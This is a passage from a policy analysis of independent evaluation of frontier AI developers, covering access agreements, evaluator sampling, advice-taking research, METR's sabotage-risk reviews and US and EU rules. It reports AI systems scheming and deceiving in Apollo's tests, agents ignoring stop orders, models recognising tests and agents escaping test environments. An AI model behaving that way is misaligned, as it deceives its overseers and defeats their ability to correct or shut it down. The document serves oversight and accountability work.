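| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; monitoring project under discussion | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
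| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | A first phase, tied to that run | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI's summary lists models and records, but no interviews | Researchers OpenAI approves |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI's common protocols | OpenAI's common protocols |
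| Right to publish | No approval needed; METR can criticise redactions | Two reports with independent conclusions; limits on what staff say | OpenAI's common protocols | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The most unusual limit in Apollo's agreement is that Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the launch tests always finish within an hour, Apollo would need to find the test records or ask OpenAI to confirm this before publishing the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. But the most important things an employee knows may be unwritten, such as why the team stopped running a longer test. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This makes refusing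 less attractive to OpenAI, though the public still won't learn what the engineer said.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Outsiders know least about those models, and OpenAI could protect its secrets with redactions. A complete ban also covers results that would not help a competitor, such as a finding that there was no test of whether a model obeys orders to stop.

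### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics of the November agreements argue that the company has retreated from that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scope was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

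Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can request unlisted employees and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the protocols as a balance between deep access and needs such as security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was opening some of its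 most sensitive tools and models.

A gradual start is reasonable, since nobody had placed four outside organisations in a frontier lab before. Some of their access is also better than an ordinary employee's, because a typical engineer probably can't query unfinished versions of every important model. The term "employee-like" is vague, since few employees can see everything at their own company.

The fairest comparison is with an employee who does the same job. An OpenAI safety researcher who wanted to know why an agent had ignored a stop order could presumably message the engineer who trained it. An Apollo researcher could do so only if that engineer were on a list, and would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing the answer. The agreements also last for weeks or months, whereas Balesni understood Altman to have promised continued access. By that standard, the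 November terms do not meet the pledge. OpenAI could still meet it in a later phase, and its competitor Anthropic accepted much broader terms in its agreement with METR.

OpenAI's announcement cited the White House pledge of September 29, the Accord on Super Intelligence, but did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is voluntary and asks only that the outside auditor or evaluator assess whether a company's safety controls are working, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The November agreements plausibly satisfy that, as Mowshowitz accepts, but he worries that OpenAI is quietly dropping the stronger commitment by citing only the weaker one. One omission is weak evidence of that, and OpenAI could easily settle the matter by saying when it expects to offer access comparable to an employee's.

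### Can six people examine a frontier lab?

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six members. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place examiners permanently. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this comparison works against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects six people with an employee's access to face an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their capacity keeping up, while important things go unreviewed.

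Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but for some questions they don't need to. Suppose four of Ines's 3,000 logs contain the fault. If the six read n logs chosen at random, the chance of missing all four is roughly (1 − n/3,000)^4. They would need to read about 1,600 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, which would take about seven working days at 40 logs per person per day.

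The number of logs evaluators need to check depends mainly on how common the fault is, and the size of the lab makes little difference. At a company with 3 million sessions and the same rate of faults, about 2,250 random logs would give them the same 95% chance of finding at least one faulty session, because the chance of missing them all is (1 − 4/3,000)^2,250, or about 0.05. They would finish in two weeks.

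Reading random logs is a poor way to find rare faults. If an agent did something disastrous once in a million sessions, the team would need to read about 3 million logs, which would take 50 years. They could have AI read the logs, though the investigators at OpenAI found their AI agents unreliable. Random reading also won't reveal a system that nobody told the evaluators about.

A tip from an employee can save a small team a lot of work. If 300 of Ines's sessions ran overnight and she told the evaluators to look there, they would need to read only about 160 logs for a 95% chance of finding the fault, and would finish in a day. OpenAI's restrictions on contact with staff may therefore hinder Apollo more than another six researchers could make up for.

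Six people can test specific claims and find fairly common faults, but they can't declare a frontier lab safe. If they discover that agents ignore orders to stop, the finding holds despite the team's small size, but if they find nothing, readers need to know how much they examined. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. This is sensible, especially if the agents' work grows much faster than the number of people checking it.

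### Timing, duration and disclosure

Charnock and colleagues published their list of design questions for embedded assessments in September 2026, before either company announced its new terms. One question is when to hold an assessment. The developer could decide each time, or the parties could agree on regular dates or on events that trigger a review, such as a serious incident. Evaluators could also arrive unannounced.

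Letting the developer choose when evaluators visit is the weakest option, because it could invite them only when it expected a good result. Unannounced visits are the hardest to prepare for, so they suit questions about ordinary behaviour, such as whether anyone responds to a monitoring alarm at 3 a.m. They are less suited to studying a training run, because evaluators need staff to prepare the data and explain it. A company could hold scheduled reviews and also allow two surprise checks a year.

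A fixed evaluation period is easy to plan, but evaluators who discover something serious in the final week may have to leave before they understand it. A flexible period gives them time to finish. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because it lets evaluators follow changes and test whether repairs still work. By that measure, Anthropic's arrangement is better designed than OpenAI's short pilots.

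After a year in the same office, evaluators with continuous access may like their hosts, share their assumptions and stop noticing things that would have startled them on the first day. Rotating the team, as Krell says large banks' examiners do, would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. If a team of six replaced one member every four months, nobody would stay longer than two years, and each newcomer would join five people who already knew the systems.

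Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators whatever access they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers tell them the reason. Usually, the evaluators have to make the case for access. Apollo's access, for example, covers agreed models, periods and questions, so it might have to negotiate again to pursue a surprising discovery outside those limits. With access by default, the developer would have to justify refusing.

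The final choice is whether to publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. A bare statement may be worse than nothing, because readers may infer that the evaluators were satisfied. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering scope, evidence, uncertainties and any advice the developer has not yet followed. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

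Some evidence should stay out of public reports, at least for a while. A detailed description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or even an AI agent, exploit the gap before anyone closes it. OpenAI's protocols include a period for responsible disclosure, which normally means giving a company time to fix a flaw before the details are published. This period needs a firm end date so that a slow repair can't keep the details secret indefinitely.

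Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public receives a redacted version. The directors of Ines's company could then read about the four sessions, the logs and the evaluators' doubts even if customers saw only a paragraph.

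## What developers do with outside advice

A company's directors can read an evaluator's full report, understand it, and still give it too little weight. Psychologists have studied this tendency in simpler settings. They ask someone for an estimate, show them another person's, and let them revise their own. They then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

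Someone who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, someone who adopts it gives it 1, and someone who moves halfway toward it gives it 0.5. Suppose the launch team at Ines's company thinks there is a 1% chance that the new agent will cause a serious accident in its first year. Evaluators say 10%, and the team settles on 3%. The team has given the advice a weight of (3 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.22.

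The result depends on how the team thinks about risk. The team has tripled its estimate, and the evaluators' figure is now only a little more than three times the team's. Measured as ratios, which are often more natural for small risks, the team has moved almost halfway to the evaluators' figure. So a weight of 0.22 doesn't prove that the team was stubborn.

### Why people move only part of the way

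*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports a series of experiments in which people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Participants listened more to better advisers, but they discounted both good and poor advice. They also formed views of advisers quickly, and the results suggest that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. If the same is true at AI developers, one false alarm could reduce an evaluator's influence more than one correct warning increases it.

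In a later experiment, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them other students' answers and paid a small bonus for accurate final estimates. On average, students moved 27% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice, and 28 of the 30 gave their own opinion more weight. In Yaniv's sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. A student who moved 27% of the way would settle on 1885. Averaging the two dates would give 1867 or 1868, much closer to the actual opening in 1869.

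Averaging doesn't always work this well, but it tends to reduce error when two people are about equally reliable and make different mistakes. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can remember the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. More knowledgeable students discounted advice more, and students generally gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. Later studies differ on the effect of distance. If Yaniv is right, though, a developer's own experts may be especially likely to discount a surprising warning.

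Power seems to make people discount advice more. In a 2011 study by See, Morrison and colleagues, *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten recently. Afterward, they saw an adviser's estimates, which were the correct answers to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about food.

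See and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received real advice from other students. The high-power group gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the low-power group. The high-power group was more confident in its first estimates, though these were no more accurate. Its final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086).

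Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from running a company, and the differences in the weight given to advice were modest. But a survey of 208 incoming business students offers some support from real workplaces. Those who said they had more power at work took slightly less advice, according to their colleagues. The colleagues also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders. Executives who worry that accepting advice looks weak may therefore be mistaken, although people may rate a colleague they like highly on everything.

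*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, reports that people discount advice less after listing reasons why it might be correct. In one study, they stopped discounting it when they first had to agree on a joint estimate with the adviser. Before deciding, executives could write down the best reasons for thinking the evaluators are right, which would take an hour at most. People also tend to give several advisers together about the same weight as one, so a developer that hears the same warning from three evaluators may respond as if only one had given it.

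### When discounting makes sense

A developer should give an evaluator's estimate as much weight as its own only if the evaluator is equally reliable. If both make random errors that have nothing to do with each other, the best weight for the evaluator's estimate is

D² / (D² + E²)

where D is the typical size of the developer's error and E is the typical size of the evaluator's. If the evaluator's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the launch team's 0.22 would be about right. If the developer's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 0.8.

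Developers can often argue that they know more than the evaluators, especially if the evaluators had only five days with the customer version. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter from the same thesis, adds that people outside laboratory experiments have good reason to be cautious, because trusting others too much can end very badly. An evaluator might misunderstand the system or be looking for a dramatic result.

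But the formula assumes that the developer's errors are random. If staff who want to launch usually underestimate the risk, the company should give outsiders more weight than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent of the developer's. If the evaluators depend on the developer's data, they may share its errors, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

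A company can also discount advice heavily and still act on it. If Ines's company has promised to delay any agent with more than a 2% chance of a serious accident, raising its estimate from 1% to 3% stops the launch, though it wouldn't if the limit were 5%. Finding out what advice achieves therefore requires looking at what developers do after receiving it.

### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

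Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Two concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine and three. The difference doesn't show how many issues Anthropic fixed, because METR added some before the final version and Anthropic also addressed some that METR had raised in other ways.

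Outside advice had its clearest effect when METR questioned Anthropic about a model's training. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not directly pushed the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Such pressure might teach a model to hide bad intentions, which would make its reasoning weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

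METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some evidence it had redacted, and Anthropic did so. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. Anthropic said it had received no such reports about sabotage. METR wanted to check the company's answers with several employees but had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies.

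On February 11, 2026, METR received a similar report from Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* exists in two versions, which makes it unusually easy to compare Anthropic's argument before and after advice. METR asked more than two dozen questions and shared a draft review on February 25. Six days later Anthropic returned a revised report. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, along with one that Anthropic had already largely resolved in private.

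One significant issue concerned Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that such goals could also arise at other stages of training. After the revision, METR went from mostly agreeing with the claim to agreeing with it.

METR's two main objections remained. It thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also thought that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, since Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first answered that the model could already be made to replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could be within three months. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which left none of the 16 holding that view.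 METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR made the same nine recommendations in both versions. Six days is seldom enough time to run new experiments, so the two versions are better evidence that Anthropic corrected its text than that it changed its research. Anthropic also influenced METR, which withdrew three minor objections after Anthropic gave it private answers that readers can't check.

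Anthropic and METR were still trying out the review process, so Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let METR publish the criticism. METR reworded only one minor issue, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR told readers to rely on the first version of the review, since it describes the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. This is a good rule for any outside review, because readers who see only a verdict on the corrected text can't tell whether the developer had to fix eight mistakes or none.

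Both sabotage reviews came too late to affect the models' original release. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if customers had not already used it for weeks without a major incident. A review after release can still change safeguards or the next model, but it can't replace advice before a launch.

METR's May 2026 review judged Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. METR criticised the design of the company's survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. This point mattered more later in the year, when Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for automated research.

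METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also relied on its own tests, which suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and on the absence of public reports that the model had done so.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
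| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| METR on the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, because of other evidence |
| METR on the argument | Mostly adequate | Several weak claims | Inadequate |
| Anthropic's response | Investigated training pressure and revised parts of the report | Revised the argument; both main objections remained | METR expected a revised public version |

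METR agreed with Anthropic all three times, but METR's advice was mainly about whether Anthropic had good reasons for its conclusion. This matters because the same weak reasoning might give the wrong answer for a more capable model. Reporting only the agreement would hide most of what METR contributed. The weight of advice can't measure this contribution either, because its formula divides by zero when the adviser's estimate equals the first estimate.

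### Advice on Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

Outside reviewers sometimes advise on whether to deploy a model at all. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, either inside or outside the company. The early version had schemed and deceived too often in Apollo's tests.

Anthropic thought the results came largely from the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet corrected. It also considered some of the test scenarios artificial. It trained the model further and released a later version, which it believed did not have the same typical risks.

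Anthropic did what Apollo asked, since it did not release the version Apollo had tested. But early versions of a model usually need more training, and Anthropic might have corrected this one anyway. The most convincing evidence that it had solved the problem would come from Apollo repeating its tests on the version customers received. Apollo's work was also useful later, when Anthropic allowed METR to discuss it with Apollo during the 2025 sabotage review.

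OpenAI gave more precise figures for the outside review of its worst-case experiment on gpt-oss, its downloadable models. According to the August 2025 model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it replaced an out-of-date virology test with a newer one. It also listed the three highly urgent recommendations it declined and explained why.

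OpenAI accepted 75% of the urgent recommendations and two of the other ten, which is consistent with taking the reviewers' priorities seriously. But the recommendations were about the experiment and how OpenAI reported it, so accepting them didn't require OpenAI to reconsider the release. The totals also give every recommendation equal weight, though a single refusal could matter more than 11 small improvements.

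### Where an unresolved finding can go

Suppose the evaluators tell Ines's company to run overnight tests before customers receive the agent, and the launch team says it will run them afterwards. Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to handle such a disagreement.

The company could handle outside advice without a formal procedure. Anthropic seems to have done this during METR's three weeks there, because METR's public report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a weakness. Anthropic fixed one serious problem less than 24 hours after METR found it. An informal system can therefore work quickly when the developer is willing, but at Ines's company the launch team's answer would probably be final.

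The evaluators could instead take their findings to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review them and oversee the response. This prevents the team under review from suppressing them. It's less useful if the officer also wants to launch or can't persuade the chief executive to delay.

A serious or unresolved finding could then go to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt the launch, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily could not. The contract needs to specify which disagreements go to directors, since sending all of them would waste the directors' time. Charnock and colleagues don't propose criteria, but METR's labels are a starting point. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is likely to affect a report's main conclusion, and "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about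 a claim without being likely to affect that conclusion. A contract could send critical issues to the board immediately, and significant ones if the company has not resolved them within 30 days.

As a last resort, the evaluators would write a largely unredacted report for a government body if the company's own procedures had failed and the danger was serious, for example if the company might be breaking the law. Government bodies may have the power to investigate or order changes. But companies might refuse to host evaluators who can report them, so Charnock and colleagues think this route may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

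Charnock and colleagues favour trying these routes in order, starting with the senior employee. They also want individual evaluators to have whistleblower protection, in case a route is missing or fails. Evaluators who have left the building may not learn until their next visit that the company did nothing. The contract could solve this by requiring the company to tell them, by a fixed date, what it has done about each serious finding.

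### The case for answering every recommendation in public

A company that receives 20 recommendations can adopt the five easiest, mention them in its system card, and never mention the other 15. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and when, explain why they decline the rest, and give regular progress updates.

The main advantage is that someone at the company would have to decide. Perhaps nobody at Ines's company ever refused to run overnight tests, and the suggestion stayed on a list while everyone worked on the launch. An executive who publishes "we decline because the tests would take three weeks" has to defend that reason. The evaluators might then answer that 50 overnight sessions would be enough and take only a few days.

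Public replies would also let readers judge the evaluators, who can be wrong or ask for things that are too expensive. A developer with good reasons for refusing benefits from publishing them. American transport law already has a similar rule, under which the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and must explain any refusal.

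Developers can reasonably object that a published reply, like any published finding, could help an attacker or become evidence in a lawsuit. For security problems, the company could give its full reply to the board and the evaluators, and publish it once the problem is fixed. The legal risk is harder to remove, but it gives the company a reason to think carefully before rejecting advice.

Evaluators might make easier recommendations if they expect people to count how many the developer accepts. This is a good reason to publish the recommendations in full and to avoid scoring companies by the percentage they adopt. OpenAI's reply on gpt-oss comes close to what Charnock and colleagues propose, although OpenAI explained its refusals only for the urgent recommendations.

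### How to tell whether advice changed a decision

When a company does what outsiders advised, the advice may not be the reason, since the company may have already planned to do it. In its draft of February 25, 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic have people try to defeat the monitoring of its coding agents. In March, a METR researcher was at Anthropic testing that monitoring. The recommendation may have helped, but an Anthropic employee initiated the project and may have begun arranging it before reading the draft.

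Psychologists can measure the weight of advice because they record a person's first estimate before that person sees the adviser's. The question about training pressure is good evidence of METR's influence for the same reason. Anthropic had already given METR a written answer, which changed after METR asked for more detail. There is no comparable public record for the early version of Opus 4, because Anthropic did not publish the plans it had before it heard from Apollo.

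Developers could create this evidence with little effort. Before opening an evaluator's report, the executive in charge would write down the planned decision, any conditions, and an estimate of the risk, and send this to the board. After reading the report, the executive would send an updated version. Directors could then ask whether each change of plan followed from the evaluators' findings. Developers could use the same method for internal warnings, such as the doubts of OpenAI's testers about the 2025 update to GPT-4o.

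The record should also include when the company received the advice, when it announced a launch date, and whether staff had already raised the same problem. If Ines reported the overnight sessions a month before the evaluators did, the company may have needed outsiders to make it listen rather than to find the fault.

Executives could deliberately write a careless first plan so that they look responsive later. A review can also work without changing the recorded plan. If the launch team knows that evaluators are coming, it may run the overnight tests itself and fix the fault before anyone writes a plan. The evaluators then find nothing, and their advice appears to have made no difference.

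A company could look for this effect by randomly choosing which teams to tell in advance that outsiders will review their work. It would tell the other teams only after they had submitted their plans, then compare how many serious faults the evaluators found in each group. With 20 deployments per group, only a large difference would be convincing.

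## Laws, agreements and funding that encourage outside review

METR, Apollo Research and other outside evaluators have mostly relied on frontier developers agreeing to host them, so a company that expects unfavorable findings can choose not to invite them. Some laws and public agreements now make it harder to avoid outside review, though they differ a lot in what they require and in the consequences of ignoring them.

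### Europe's rule for testing before a launch

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests before a release. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one accepted way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

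The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to the company's own tests (safety chapter, Appendix 3.5). The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, good information security, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they see. These qualifications don't cover who pays the evaluators. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It also can't store or analyse their test runs without permission, which matters because a company that could read the evaluators' questions could train its model to answer them well.

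A company can skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on some quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference likely to make it materially riskier.

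Ines's company would have trouble claiming this exception if it took her four sessions seriously. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, which it defines partly as people losing the ability to reliably shut a model down. A new tendency to ignore orders to stop is arguably a known difference that increases this risk. But the person who makes the comparison may have read only her manager's line about "rare instruction-following errors", and could honestly conclude that the company knows of no such difference. A failure of internal escalation could therefore also prevent outside review.

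The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible when experts are scarce, though a company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offers terms that good ones refuse.

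Besides asking for documents, the EU can test a model itself through its AI Office. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, so a developer with sales of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million.

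The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, but a developer can still put a model on the market without asking permission, and the Commission can act afterwards. The power to withdraw a model from the market is also poorly suited to one that only employees use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings, as early as December 2026 but possibly in January, over agents that got out of test environments. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, developers will have to take European law into account long before launch.

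### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use third parties. It doesn't require outside review, so a company could comply with a framework that says it seldom uses outside evaluators. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

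An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly third-party audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't require an audit. It does require a more detailed framework than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois became the first state to require an outside audit of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce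 it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before it was signed, lets auditors read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer can make them do so on its premises and limit their notes. Under this version, the developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

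Under the Illinois bill, an auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. The bill also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them had enough authority. That assessment could reveal how a warning like Ines's was softened as it moved up the company. But the audit is annual, so customers might have been using the agent for months before it takes place.

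The fines are small. The smallest company the law covers would risk at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue by skipping its first audit. Companies will probably comply anyway, because openly refusing would look very bad in any later lawsuit. The pre-signing version of the law also lets a developer follow a federal rule instead, if that rule requires an equivalent independent audit.

### Promises with room to decline

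Developers' safety frameworks make only qualified promises of outside review. In the wording Charnock and colleagues collected, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluations "as appropriate", while OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small update may not justify a month of outside testing. But the company decides what is appropriate, which also weakens SB 53. To fine a company for skipping a review, California would have to show that the review was appropriate under the company's own framework. A clause requiring outside testing of every model above a certain threshold would be much easier to enforce.

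The US government tests models under agreements with developers. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that remain unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. But NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release or penalty for a company that stops cooperating.

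In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by August 1, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House then decided not to publish it. The companies that officials briefed may find the framework useful, but the public can't tell how hard it is for a model to pass.

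The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is a public two-page document signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee may be the most valuable layer because it is supposed to receive reports directly from the auditor and make sure the company fixes the problems. This would let outside findings reach the board without going through the chief executive.

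The auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor could therefore truthfully answer yes about a monitor that works as designed but ignores overnight sessions.

In early December each of the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The auditors could therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against, and the agreement sets no deadline for them to finish. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies also "will aim" to have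 their board committees meet by the end of January, which is weaker than a promise.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Any signatory could leave and lose only goodwill. That loss may still matter to six rivals who signed together in public, especially if the White House keeps asking about the deadlines.

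| Instrument | Whom it covers | Outside review it calls for | From when | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories; others must comply with the AI Act in another way | Independent tests before a model reaches the market, with two exceptions | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales; the Commission can ask for the model's withdrawal |
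| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None, but the company must describe its approach and keep to it | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No yearly audit | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
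| CAISI agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus earlier partners | Government tests before and after release | May 2026 for the newest | No announced penalty |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Embarrassment |

The European Commission is the only body behind these instruments with a specific power to take a model off the market. A US court might order changes in a case like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but that could take years. A company can leave the accord or end its cooperation with CAISI. It could leave the EU code too, but it would still have to comply with the AI Act.

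### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under all of the American arrangements except government testing, the developer chooses its own examiner and usually pays it, which gives the examiner a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

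The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants and published the results in 2013. They left 240 plants with the usual system, in which each plant picked and paid its auditor. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

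Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

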